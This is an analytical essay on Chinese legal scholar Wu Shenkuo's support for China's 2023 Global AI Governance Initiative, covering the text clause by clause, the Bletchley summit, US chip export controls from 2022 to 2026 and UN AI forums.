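# Wu Shenkuo on global AI governance and China's Global AI Governance Initiative

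## Wu Shenkuo and the Initiative of October 2023

Wu Shenkuo (吴沈括) is a Chinese scholar of criminal and internet law at Beijing Normal University, and one of the experts Chinese state media quote on rules for artificial intelligence (AI). He has publicly backed the Global AI Governance Initiative ("the Initiative"), a short statement of principles that Xi Jinping, China's president, announced on 18 October 2023. The Initiative is part of a wider dispute over who should write international rules for AI. China's government argues for UN-centred governance, in which states agree the rules at the United Nations, where every state has a seat. It contrasts this with Western-led rulemaking, meaning rules and declarations initiated by the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom or the G7 group of rich democracies.

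### Wu's work as a lawyer

As a doctoral student at the University of Verona in Italy, Wu made the first Italian translation of China's Criminal Code and explained the code's historical and political background at its presentation in Turin, according to the university's magazine, Univrmagazine. Wu received a research grant after the doctorate. The magazine also describes a comparative study of the legal problems of internet use, part of Wu's continuing work with Lorenzo Picotti, the criminal law professor who had supervised the thesis. Wu then returned to China and won an associate professorship at Beijing Normal University.

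Wu's connection with Italy has lasted. *Comparative Studies on Cybercrime Repression in Italy and China* (Wu, 2025) compares how the two countries define cybercrimes and when they hold companies liable. One of its themes is the difference between offences of abstract danger, where the law punishes conduct because it is generally dangerous, and offences of concrete danger, where a prosecutor must show that the conduct put something at risk in the case at hand. This work is very different from diplomacy, which is relevant when Wu comments on the Initiative, a text that contains no offences or penalties.

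BNU Law School's *Build a Clean Cyberspace with Good Laws and Sound Governance* (2025) lists Wu only as associate professor and doctoral supervisor. In November 2023, Xinhua, the state news agency, identified Wu as vice director of the research centre of the Internet Society of China, an industry association.

That page also summarises a speech in which Wu discussed the Initiative, given at a forum on internet law in Hefei on 10 June 2025. Two bureaus of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, helped to organise the forum. Wu called "people-centered and AI for good" the core tenet of the Initiative and said that this principle had run through China's legal practice on AI from the beginning. The principle could have guided that practice before the Initiative existed, but the Initiative itself could not have, since China's rules on generative AI took effect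 in August 2023, two months before Xi announced it. Wu also pointed to the State Council's plan to advance AI legislation in 2025, and said that China would take part in shaping global AI rules and strive to lead the process.

### What a quotation in state media can show

State media are news outlets that the Chinese party-state owns or controls. Xinhua is the government's news agency, China Daily is an English-language newspaper under the Communist Party's publicity department, and Global Times is a tabloid from the publishing house of People's Daily, the party's main newspaper. All three report real events and quote real people, but they also advocate for policies that carry Xi's name. The China Daily editorial *Cooperation makes AI public good for world* (2025) credits Xi's Initiative with "contributing China's wisdom". The Global Times feature *China advances global AI governance on all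 fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026) goes further and calls China's work on AI governance "humanity's answer to the future".

An expert quoted in such a paper has spoken in public and presumably accepts being associated with the policy, but readers learn little else about the expert's own view. Reporters choose which sentences to keep, and editors at these outlets don't want to quote an expert who thinks a presidential initiative is empty or mistaken. The absence of criticism is therefore weak evidence that the expert has none. It would be just as careless to assume that the expert is insincere, since many Chinese lawyers may well believe, as many people elsewhere do, that the UN is the right place to make AI rules.

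Tsinghua University's *Industry experts call for AI governance, cooperation* (2023), a reprint of Xinhua's report from that year's internet conference in Wuzhen, reports Wu's remarks only in indirect speech, so the wording may be the reporter's. The two experts in it who discuss the Initiative, Wu and Zhu Rongsheng of a Tsinghua security institute, both support it. Wu's reported remarks also closely resemble the official summary of the Initiative in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a month earlier. Wu may have agreed with that summary and repeated it, or the reporter may have rewritten a looser speech in official phrasing, and the printed text is consistent with both.

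The summary of the Hefei speech is slightly better evidence, because it comes from Wu's own employer and includes some argument. But someone other than Wu wrote it, and the regulator helped run the event.

### Launch and legal status

Xi announced the Initiative in Beijing, in the opening speech of the third Belt and Road Forum, a summit on China's programme of infrastructure and investment abroad. The Foreign Ministry's spokesperson summarised it the same day under three aspects (development, security and governance) and grouped it with Xi's earlier Global Development, Global Security and Global Civilization Initiatives. The summary omits military AI, privacy, discrimination and the clause on obeying other countries' laws, all of which the full text covers.

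On 23 October China's ambassador to the United Nations sent the whole text of the Initiative to the Secretary-General "for your reference" and asked the UN to circulate it under five agenda items of the General Assembly (Zhang, 2023, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*). These included the criminal use of information technology and, more surprisingly, the convention on biological weapons, which the Initiative never mentions. The UN issued the letter as an Assembly document dated 30 October, which gave the text a document number and a readership among diplomats. This did not make it a UN position, since governments routinely ask for letters to be circulated this way and the Assembly does not vote on them.

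The Initiative therefore binds no one. A treaty binds the states that consent to it, usually by signing and ratifying it. The English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), has no place for signatures, date of entry into force or means of enforcement, and it introduces its principles with the words "we would like to suggest".

The Initiative probably does not bind even China. A state can bind itself under international law by making a public promise, and in 1974 the International Court of Justice held France to its statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. But the court looked for an intention to be bound, which is hard to find in the Initiative's list of suggestions to the whole world about what "we should" do.

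Shen and Chen (2025), in *人工智能国际法与国内法的双向互动* ("The two-way interaction of international and domestic AI law"), count "initiative-type soft law" (倡议型软法), Chinese lawyers' name for texts like the Initiative, among the existing forms of international AI law. Soft law consists of norms that states may follow but have no legal duty to follow. By contrast, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law is a treaty, the first international one on AI according to Shen and Wu Bingxuan (2025) in *人工智能治理需要什么样的国际条约* ("What kind of international treaty does AI governance need?"). They consider the convention inadequate, partly because too few states took part, and advise China to keep developing soft-law initiatives while also helping to make binding international law.

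Soft law can still matter if governments keep using it, and China has kept using the Initiative. In *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, Ma (2025) said that it provided "a blueprint and direction" for global AI governance. In November 2025, China (2025) opened its contribution to a UN commission on science and technology with the Initiative's text. *China's vision for global AI governance* (2026), a commentary from the Tsinghua institute CISS, treats it as "the normative foundation" for China's later proposals. These sources are all Chinese, so they are evidence that China has kept using the Initiative but not that other governments have accepted its principles.

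### The text, clause by clause

After a short preamble, the Initiative has eleven paragraphs of suggestions, each beginning with "we". The word means China in "we oppose" and "we support", but seems to mean everybody in "we should". This makes it difficult to work out who would have to do what.

Under the Initiative's opening clause, on people-centred development, AI should increase the wellbeing of humanity, respect "the rights and interests of humanity" and help with problems such as climate change and biodiversity loss. People-centred development is half of what Wu called the core tenet in Hefei. The clause assigns no specific duties, so no government or company could be shown to have broken it. The English text does not use the phrase "human rights", which is in the title of the European convention.

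The more substantive clause on sovereignty says that whoever provides AI products and services to another country should respect its sovereignty and "strictly abide by" its laws. In practice, this applies to companies and to any state that supplies AI itself. The Chinese original, *全球人工智能治理倡议* from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, adds that suppliers should accept the jurisdiction of the other country's law (接受他国法律管辖), a requirement missing from the English version. Under this clause, an American chatbot in China would have to follow Chinese content rules, and a Chinese chatbot in France would have to follow European law.

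The same clause opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in other countries' internal affairs. It is aimed mainly at states, though a company could do most of these things too. The Chinese wording is again a little sharper because it opposes using *advantages* in AI technology for these purposes, which directs the objection at whoever leads in AI. The clause also protects each country's "social systems and social order", a broad category that a government could stretch to cover foreign criticism that reaches its citizens through an AI product.

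Military use comes up in the clause on developing AI "for good", the other half of Wu's core tenet. The clause starts with "we must", the only "must" in the English text, but the Chinese uses the ordinary word for "should" (应), so the English wording does not signal a stronger obligation. Under this clause, AI development should respect international law, and countries should work together against misuse by terrorists and organised criminals. All states, "especially major countries", should take a prudent and responsible attitude to military AI. This is a modest request, since the Initiative rules out no weapon or military use and does not require that a person make the decision to fire.

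The Initiative's most pointed political clause is on equality. It says all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". Such a right implies that any state able to obstruct another country's AI has a duty not to. The Initiative accordingly opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries' AI, as well as disrupting the supply chain through technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures". The text names no country, but the United States had tightened its limits on selling advanced chips to China the day before Xi's speech.

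It is less clear what the right includes. Most people would agree that no state may forbid another to build AI. The Initiative moves from this claim to a much stronger one, that a state wrongs another by declining to sell it the best chips, without giving any argument for the step.

This clause also calls for AI technologies to be publicly available under open-source terms. Chinese developers have done a fair amount of this, and Chen and Gu cite the large model Kimi K3, which anyone can download. But the sentence calls for "global collaboration" and does not require any particular company to publish its models.

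The clause on testing does mention developers directly. "R&D entities", which would include companies and laboratories, should make AI more explainable and predictable, keep it under human control, and build systems that others can review, monitor and trace. The rest of the clause calls on governments to set up a system of testing and assessment based on risk level, with "agile governance", meaning rules that regulators can revise quickly. According to BNU Law School, a speaker at the Hefei forum noted that the EU's AI Act also classifies systems by risk and puts uses in the courts in its high-risk category. The Initiative does not define risk categories or specify who should do the testing or what should happen to a system that fails.

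Under the privacy clause, lawmakers should "gradually" establish and improve laws that protect personal information. China also opposes the theft, leaking and illegal collection of this information by anyone. The word "illegal" limits this considerably, because data collection that a government authorises by statute is legal under its own law. Under the non-discrimination clause, AI should not be biased on the basis of ethnicity, belief, nationality or gender. The clause doesn't specify who should act on it, but it covers data collection, algorithm design and product development, which are mostly the work of companies.

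Three further clauses have less substance. One calls for ethical principles, ethics reviews and clear lines of responsibility, which would presumably be a job for governments and research institutions. Another encourages the use of AI to prevent AI risks but doesn't specify who should do this. The third, on decision-making, is more interesting because it covers how states should negotiate. They should do so by consensus, gradually, and with "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries". Consensus gives small states real influence, but it also lets any determined state hold up a rule it dislikes, which is in tension with the Initiative's earlier call for agile governance.

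Under the last clause, developing countries should have a greater voice in AI governance and receive help to close the gap with richer ones. Diplomats call such help capacity building, meaning support for the skills, computing power and institutions that a country needs to use and govern AI. The states able to give this help would naturally be the ones addressed, but the English text reads "efforts should be made" and specifies no donor, sum or deadline. In 2024 China followed up with a separate action plan on capacity building, which China Daily presents as a set of practical measures to carry out the Initiative.

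The same clause contains the commitment to UN-centred governance, which is limited to supporting "discussions within the United Nations framework to establish an international institution to govern AI". It does not specify what powers the institution would have, whether it could conduct inspections, or whether it would be part of the UN or only result from talks held there. China later proposed a body of its own, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which was established in Shanghai in July 2026.

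## Wu's case for the Initiative and the dispute over Western-led rules, 2023

Wu's earliest known remarks on the Initiative come from the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, eastern China, held from 8 to 10 November 2023. Xinhua summarized them in three sentences in a report reprinted by Tsinghua University. Wu described AI as a new field in human development that brings major opportunities but also unpredictable risks and challenges. Wu said the Initiative sets out China's plan for AI governance in terms of development, security and governance. Wu also said that all parties should work together to implement it, and that this would help them cope with the conflicting rules, social risks and ethical challenges that science and technology bring.

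### Official phrases and Wu's addition

Most of this is official language. The first two sentences follow the Foreign Ministry's summary of 18 October. The third follows Xi's video speech at the opening of the same conference, which appears in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Xi Jinping Delivers a Video Speech at the Opening Ceremony* (2023).

| Wu, in Xinhua's paraphrase | Closest official wording | Official source |
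|---|---|---|
| "major opportunities, but also unpredictable risks and challenges" | "major opportunities and hard-to-predict risks and challenges" | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 18 October |
| "systematically elaborated" China's plan "from three aspects" | "systematically outlines China's proposals on AI governance from three aspects" | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 18 October |
| "conflict of rules, social risks and ethical challenges" | "conflicts in rules, social risks and ethical challenges" | Xi's speech, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 8 November |
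| Implementing the Initiative "will help" with these three problems | No direct equivalent | None |

In a passage on cybersecurity, Xi called for proper handling of the three problems, then said China was ready to work with all parties to implement the Initiative. Wu connected the two statements by presenting the Initiative as a way to handle the problems. This added little, since the Foreign Ministry had already called the Initiative a constructive approach to "universal concerns" about AI. But the connection is the only part of Wu's remarks that looks like Wu's own argument, assuming the reporter didn't supply it.

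China Daily's *习近平向2023年世界互联网大会乌镇峰会开幕式发表视频致辞* (2023) prints the Chinese text of Xi's speech above an English news summary that loses some of the meaning of "conflict of rules". The Chinese phrase, 规则冲突, means that rules clash. In the summary, technology brings risks and challenges "to rules, society and ethics". This is a different problem, because technology can outpace one country's rules without any clash between countries. Xinhua's English version of Wu's remarks keeps the idea of a clash, which is also the problem closest to Wu's comparative work on Italian and Chinese law.

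### A company under two laws

Suppose a Chinese company sells German employers software that ranks job applicants, and keeps the training data on servers in China. The EU's AI Act, still a draft when Wu spoke, classifies recruitment software as high-risk and lets regulators inspect the data used to develop it. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without approval from the Chinese authorities. A German regulator checking the software would probably count as such a body. If the regulator demands the data and Beijing refuses approval, the company must break one of the two laws or give up its German customers.

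Beijing might well refuse. Qiao-Franco and van Beek (2025) explain in *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance* that China's data rules cover much more than personal data, including many types of data that matter to national security, regime stability and economic development.

Most differences between national AI laws cause less trouble than this. For example, Chinese rules require providers to label deepfakes. A company that also operates in a country without that requirement can legally label them everywhere or build two versions of its product, though either choice may cost money.

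The Initiative offers the recruitment company little direct help. Its sovereignty clause requires suppliers to obey the laws of the country they sell to, but the company's problem is that it must also obey Chinese law. The call for standards "based on broad consensus" is more promising. China and the EU could agree, for example, that European inspectors may examine training data on a server in China with a Chinese official present, which would remove the conflict. But they would have to negotiate that agreement themselves. Wu's claim that the Initiative would help is plausible only if it leads to further agreements, and Wu doesn't explain in the reported remarks how it would.

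### The complaint in Global Times

Wu's next known comment on the Initiative came in his Hefei speech of June 2025. No remark by Wu from 2023 or later on Western-led rulemaking has turned up.

Other people made that complaint in 2023, many of them in Global Times. The newspaper's report on the launch, *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative, offering an open approach* (2023), does not quote Wu. It cites unnamed experts who say that Western countries want to set AI rules mostly to protect their own interests. It also cites the American outlet Politico, which reported in August that Western countries were "competing to write the definitive rules for artificial intelligence" and had run into difficulty because "they all want to win". Ma Jihua, an industry analyst in Beijing, said that countries lagging behind in AI should help to set the rules "instead of being spectators", and objected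 to forcing them to follow rules that others had set.

Politico's reporting supports the claim that Western governments were competing, but if they were competing with each other, they are harder to see as a bloc imposing one set of rules. China was competing too. South China Morning Post's *President Xi Jinping tells Chinese internet conference he seeks keen eye* (2023) listed China and the United States among the countries that had rushed to set rules for AI. Global Times, in its own voice, presented China as one of the first countries to regulate AI-generated content in *China-proposed Global AI Governance Initiative receives positive feedback* (2023).

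Ma's point about having to follow other people's rules is stronger. A Kenyan company that wants European customers has to meet European requirements, though Kenya has no vote on them. Large markets have this power without any treaty, and poorer countries have little say over its use. But China is badly placed to object, because its own Initiative calls for suppliers to obey the laws of the countries they sell to. The complaint works better against international rules that a few governments draft and then present to everyone else.

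Chinese officials made roughly this argument at a seminar in Beijing in late November. Gao Lin of the Cyberspace Administration said some developing countries did not want a few developed countries to decide the rules, but Global Times doesn't report which countries Gao meant.

### China at Bletchley Park

The British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, two weeks after Xi announced the Initiative. The summit is a useful test of the complaint because a Western government called it and chose the guests.

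Many people in Britain objected to inviting China to the summit. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, asked Rishi Sunak to reconsider and to work with allies instead, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023). Relations were already poor. The UK had kept the Chinese company Huawei out of its 5G network and, with its allies, had blamed Chinese state-backed hackers for the 2021 attack on Microsoft Exchange. Sunak replied that a serious AI strategy had to try to involve all the leading AI powers. China's attendance was still uncertain two days before the summit, and Chatham House thought Beijing was leaving itself room to withdraw after the latest American chip controls.

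China did attend the summit, and Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology (not to be confused with Wu Shenkuo), spoke at the opening session. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023) reported that the delegation asked for greater representation of developing countries. China then signed the Bletchley Declaration, along with 27 other countries and the EU. The signatories recognised that AI could cause catastrophic harm and agreed to work together on safety research. Like the Initiative, the declaration is not binding.

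The UK nevertheless kept China out of some sessions. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, told Bloomberg Television that it might not be appropriate for China to join sessions where "like-minded countries" would be working together. Global Times' *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance* (2023) connected this with earlier reports that the UK had considered barring Chinese delegates from half the sessions over fears of spying, which the newspaper called unfounded. It also included a response from Qin An of the China Society of Police Law, who argued that AI governance needs the whole international community and that the like-minded countries were following the United States in forming a "small circle" against China.

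Qin's reply is partly persuasive. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading AI companies that governments should help test new models before release. This agreement was more practical than the declaration, and Sunak's reason for inviting China seems to apply to it too. But the companies were mostly American and could hardly have discussed testing unreleased models freely in front of a government that the UK and its allies accused of hacking, a concern Qin did not address.

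China spoke at the opening of the Bletchley summit and was free not to sign the declaration, so "spectator" is still the wrong word for it. The word fits much better for the more than 160 UN members that did not sign, including most African countries, though Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda did. Global Times also quoted Li Zonghui, a specialist in AI law at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, who was far more positive and expected people to look back on the declaration as the origin of AI governance.

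### Criticisms of the Initiative and the Chinese answers

Critics can object to the Initiative too, and Wu doesn't address any of their main objections in his known remarks. The most obvious objection is that the Initiative is so vague that a government could endorse every clause and change nothing. Firmer proposals were available at the time, even in Chinese state media. In Global Times' *Leading experts hail China's initiative on AI governance* (2023), Brian Tse, the founder of the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, suggested that China and the United States jointly commit to banning AI from launching nuclear weapons, a promise specific enough to make clear what would count as breaking it.

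The best defence is that countries must agree on principles before they can agree on duties. Zhu Rongsheng, in Xinhua's Wuzhen report, called the lack of international consensus one of the hardest parts of AI governance and said the Initiative gave countries something to discuss. China's domestic policy developed in this order. Qiao-Franco and van Beek describe the 2017 national AI plan as mostly a wish list and find that policy became narrower and more precise from 2019, with fines for breaking some of the later rules. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai sees a similar change internationally since 2025, from principles towards institutions, capacity building and projects.

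This is a reasonable defence of China's policy as a whole, though it more or less concedes the point about the 2023 text. The domestic comparison also has a weakness, because Chinese regulators could turn a wish list into law on their own authority, while a global consensus needs the agreement of governments that disagree with China on many issues.

The more serious objection is to the Initiative's emphasis on sovereignty. China has long promoted "cyber sovereignty", the principle that each state governs the internet within its own borders, and critics abroad have often said that it shields censorship. Xi called for respect for cyber sovereignty again at Wuzhen, and the Initiative applies much the same principle to AI, even where local law suppresses criticism of the government. The Chinese word for "security", *anquan*, makes the problem worse because, as Qiao-Franco and van Beek point out,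 it covers both the safety of a technology and the security of the state. They also note that China's deepfake rules serve to control political content online as well as to prevent discrimination and exploitation.

A defender of the Initiative could answer that all governments expect foreign companies to obey local law, and that otherwise the countries with the best AI would decide what people elsewhere can read. The same clause would protect a democracy from foreign disinformation during an election. Speaking about China's own rules, Gao said regulators draw "red lines" so that companies can apply the technology better. He said over 30 Chinese models had completed the official filing process by November 2023.

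This is a good answer on foreign interference but a much weaker one on how governments treat their own citizens, because the Initiative mentions their rights and interests only in general terms. The number of filed models shows that companies can do business under China's rules, but it is little evidence of how freely people can use the products.

Other critics see the Initiative as a bid for influence among developing countries. SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China, expected the Initiative's emphasis on these countries to benefit China economically and strengthen Beijing's leadership among them. Chinese experts have been fairly open about part of this strategy. According to Qiao-Franco and van Beek, many of them think the West is an unwilling partner and advise China to look to the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America).

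China can admit that it wants influence, because a country can gain influence by offering others something they need. Zhu argued that the Initiative gives developing countries a stronger voice and more equal opportunities. Tse gave the example of China's Peng Cheng Laboratory, which has built a dataset that includes over 50 languages from Belt and Road countries. This could help developers serve speakers whose languages they often neglect.

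There is less evidence of what developing countries themselves thought in 2023. Global Times ended its launch report with Kairat Sarybay, the head of a 28-member Asian security forum, who hoped that China could help with technological development, but he said this two days before Xi announced the Initiative. Better evidence of demand came in July 2026, when APP's *Can China's Artificial Intelligence governance experience travel?* reported from Shanghai that 29 countries had signed the founding agreement of WAICO, about as many as signed at Bletchley.

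Chinese experts also disagree, perhaps without noticing, about what it would mean for developing countries to have a voice. Li told Global Times that China can represent the voice of the Global South, while Ma wanted the countries that lag behind to take part themselves in setting the rules.

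## Chip export controls and United Nations forums, 2023 to 2026

The Initiative objects to states obstructing other countries' AI, and the obvious target is US export controls, which limit sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China and some other destinations. No remark by Wu on these controls or on the role of the United Nations has turned up, and the Chinese case on both has come from officials and other experts. In Hefei in June 2025, Wu said that China would strive to lead the making of global rules, but Beijing Normal University's summary mentions no forum for this. Three months later, Wu chaired a roundtable at a China-Africa internet forum in Xiamen. Beijing Normal University's *Artificial Intelligence Development and Governance Sub-forum* (2025) records the panellists' views but not Wu's. A different Wu, the Foreign Ministry counsellor Wu Jianjian, promoted WAICO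 at that forum.

### The chip rules of October 2023

The United States first restricted exports of AI chips to China in October 2022, then expanded the rules in October 2023 and December 2024, according to ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*. The 2022 rules covered a chip only if it was both very fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips used to train AI, responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its chips for the Chinese market that exchanged data more slowly.

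On 17 October 2023 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this gap by dropping the connection test. Its new measure, total processing performance, multiplies the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that scored 4,800 or more needed a licence for export to China, which BIS would normally refuse. Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of about 15,800, more than three times the limit. The H800 computes just as fast, so the new rule took it off the Chinese market too.

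BIS also limited performance density, the score divided by the chip's area, so that buyers couldn't get around the rule by using many small chips. Somewhat weaker chips fell into a lower tier that required advance notice to BIS. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China with a score of about 2,370, just below that tier's threshold of 2,400.

The rules required exporters to get licences to send the best chips to about 40 more countries, because BIS feared that buyers there would resell them. Exporters also needed licences to supply companies headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to a subsidiary elsewhere.

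### Changes from December 2024 to June 2026

In December 2024 the Biden administration extended its export controls to more chipmaking equipment and to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to AI chips, as CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* describes. The additions were aimed at China's ability to make its own AI chips, which need that memory like Nvidia's do.

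The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 was much broader. It would have given a small group of close allies almost unrestricted access to American chips, kept China shut out, and capped the computing power that most other countries could import. It also put controls on the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most powerful closed models. China's Commerce Ministry complained that the rule would obstruct third parties' normal trade with China, according to Global Times' *US claim of using Huawei AI chips 'anywhere' breaks its export controls* (2025).

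The Trump administration began to withdraw the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, and said the rule would have stifled American innovation. On the same day BIS issued guidance that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. It also warned of consequences for companies that let American chips be used to train Chinese models.

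The administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, then decided in the summer to license them. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* interpreted the decision to license as an attempt to return to the policy of before October 2022 and keep China dependent on American technology, and doubted that this suited Beijing's drive for self-reliance. Beijing was unenthusiastic. Tang (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*, reported that China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over possible "backdoor safety risks" in the H20.

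The same thing happened with the H200, a more powerful chip that Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell to China. In April 2026 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told a Senate hearing that none had been sold because China's central government had not let companies buy them. Reuters attributed the lack of sales to disagreements over the terms of sale in both countries. Both accounts appear in *Washington moves to block Chinese firms located outside China* (2026), a Global Times report republished by CCPIT, China's trade promotion council.

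On 31 May 2026 BIS tightened the controls further, saying it would enforce licence requirements on advanced chips for Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, in places such as Malaysia. A chip industry source told Reuters that hundreds of thousands of chips had been exported during the year in which the administration left this route open. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had.

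The US government was also trying to sell more AI to other countries. In March 2026 the Commerce Department invited American companies to propose complete AI packages for export, while BIS was drafting a new tiered review for chips. Fudan University (2026) described this combination as a dual-track approach that tightened access to chips while exporting American technology and security standards.

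### The Chinese complaint

Chinese critics say that the controls deny China equal access to AI and interfere in trade between other countries. The evidence for these two complaints differs.

The argument from equal access starts from sovereignty. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting* (2025) reports that Ma called for "sovereign equality" in AI governance, including every country's right to develop AI. Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian had said in February 2025 that the United States "overstretched the concept of security" and used trade and technology as tools, according to CGTN (2025), the international arm of China's state broadcaster.

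The H20 and H200 make it harder to argue that China is cut off from chips, since Washington allowed their sale and Beijing discouraged or prevented companies from buying them. A defender of China's position could answer that the H200 is a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which remained off limits, and that China can't depend on a supplier who stops sales in April and resumes them in the summer. These are good reasons to turn the chips down, but they show that China was offered second-best chips on uncertain terms, which is different from being cut off.

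The complaint about other countries' trade is more convincing. If a Malaysian company used Huawei's Ascend chips in a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, the guidance of May 2025 would treat that as a violation of American law, even though neither company is American and the chips never enter the United States. Zhou Mi, a trade researcher at an institute under China's Commerce Ministry, argued that export controls exist to restrict a country's own technology, while this guidance was meant to hold back another country's products (Li, 2025, *Trade experts*). He Yongqian, a spokeswoman for the Commerce Ministry, called the guidance "unilateral bullying" (Zhong, 2025, *US curbs on Chinese chips slammed*). A commentary from CGTN (2025) added that it infringed other nations' right to choose their own path in AI.

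BIS has an answer to Zhou. It holds that Huawei's chips were probably designed with American software or made with American equipment, without the required licence. On this view the technology is partly American, and anyone using the chips is handling goods produced in breach of US law. But hardly any advanced chip is made without some American tool, so by the same reasoning Washington could claim authority over almost all of them, including those that pass between two countries that have no dispute with the United States.

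China has made such claims itself, however. In October 2025 its Commerce Ministry announced that foreign companies would need Chinese licences to export certain goods made abroad with even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. The rule relied on much the same legal idea that Chinese experts call "long-arm jurisdiction" when Washington uses it. China suspended the rule a month later as part of a truce with the United States.

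### The American case and its critics

American officials defend the controls on security grounds. Before the first US-China government talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, one official said that China was deploying AI in its military and civilian sectors in ways that undermined American and allied security. Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) quotes the remark to criticise it.

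Supporters of the controls also want to keep a lead in computing power, which is a reason to withhold chips from Chinese hospitals as well as the Chinese army. McGuire (2025) told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that advanced chips were the largest advantage the United States had over China in AI. The best American chips were then five times better than the best Chinese chip, McGuire said, and American companies had far more of them. China spent $385 billion on imported semiconductors in 2024, more than it spent on oil.

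Not all Americans accept this. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025) agrees that American companies shouldn't sell advanced AI technology to the Chinese military, but calls cutting them off from the whole Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease". The disagreement depends largely on whether exporters can tell military customers from civilian ones. A ban on military sales alone won't achieve much if the army can rent a chip the day after it is sold to a cloud company in Shanghai. But if the army needs few chips and can smuggle them anyway, a ban on all sales costs American companies a lot and protects little.

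Many critics in both countries also think the controls are self-defeating. Bill Gates said in 2025 that they had forced China to go "full speed ahead" in making chips, and Zhou and the industry analyst Ma Jihua made the same argument in June 2026. Fan (2025), in *Experts pan latest US export controls*, had reported similar predictions when the diffusion rule came out. This is probably partly true, since a Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia has a strong reason to buy from Huawei. But China already wanted its own chip industry. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) dates the country's national semiconductor policy to 2014, eight years before the first AI chip controls. The controls may have sped up a policy Beijing would have pursued anyway.

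### The lead in chips and the lead in models

In McGuire's comparison, China was well behind in hardware in late 2025, in both the quality of its best chip and the number of chips it could make. Low output makes the quality gap harder to offset, because a developer with weaker chips needs more of them to do the same work. Chinese state media emphasize how fast the industry is improving. The CGTN commentary on Huawei's chips claimed that the controls had failed to meet their goal and had spurred rapid progress at Huawei and other Chinese chip companies. Both accounts may be right, since China's chip industry could be improving quickly and still be far behind.

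A lead in chips doesn't have to produce an equal lead in AI models. Chinese developers may have had more American chips than the rules intended, through foreign subsidiaries or older purchases, and they can learn from published research and from American models. Chinese models might well be better if the controls had never existed, but nobody can observe how good they would be. McGuire's figures therefore support the claim that the United States has a large lead in computing power, but they can't show how much that lead holds Chinese models back.

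Computing power is needed to train a good model, and it also limits how many people and companies can use the model at once. The controls may hurt China more in running models than in training them, because Chinese developers can learn from other people's models but still need chips to run their own.

### Resolutions and a panel at the United Nations

The United States and China supported each other's AI resolutions at the UN in 2024 despite their dispute over chips. In March the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, which the United States had drafted and China co-sponsored, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. In July it adopted a resolution on AI capacity building that China had drafted and the United States co-sponsored. Both passed without a vote, and neither is binding.

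The Chinese resolution also called for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment for AI, which sounds like a criticism of export controls. The United States could co-sponsor it while enforcing the controls because the resolution did not oblige anyone to sell anything. The co-sponsorship is still hard to reconcile with the claim that the West opposes any role for the UN, but it is better evidence that countries could agree at the UN without committing to much.

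In September 2024 world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, which provided for a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments (Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, *Research Report on Global AI Governance*, 2024). The General Assembly set up both in August 2025, though neither can make rules. The panel has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and summarise research on AI without telling governments what to do. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting for governments and other participants.

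China welcomed them. At the Dialogue's launch in New York on 25 September 2025, Ma Zhaoxu called the resolution that created them a significant step forward. Chinese diplomats have since continued to describe the UN as the "main channel" for AI governance, most recently in Xinhua's *Envoy* (2026). China has also pursued capacity building there through a Group of Friends, an informal circle of governments. Fu Cong addressed the group in May (*Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, 2026).

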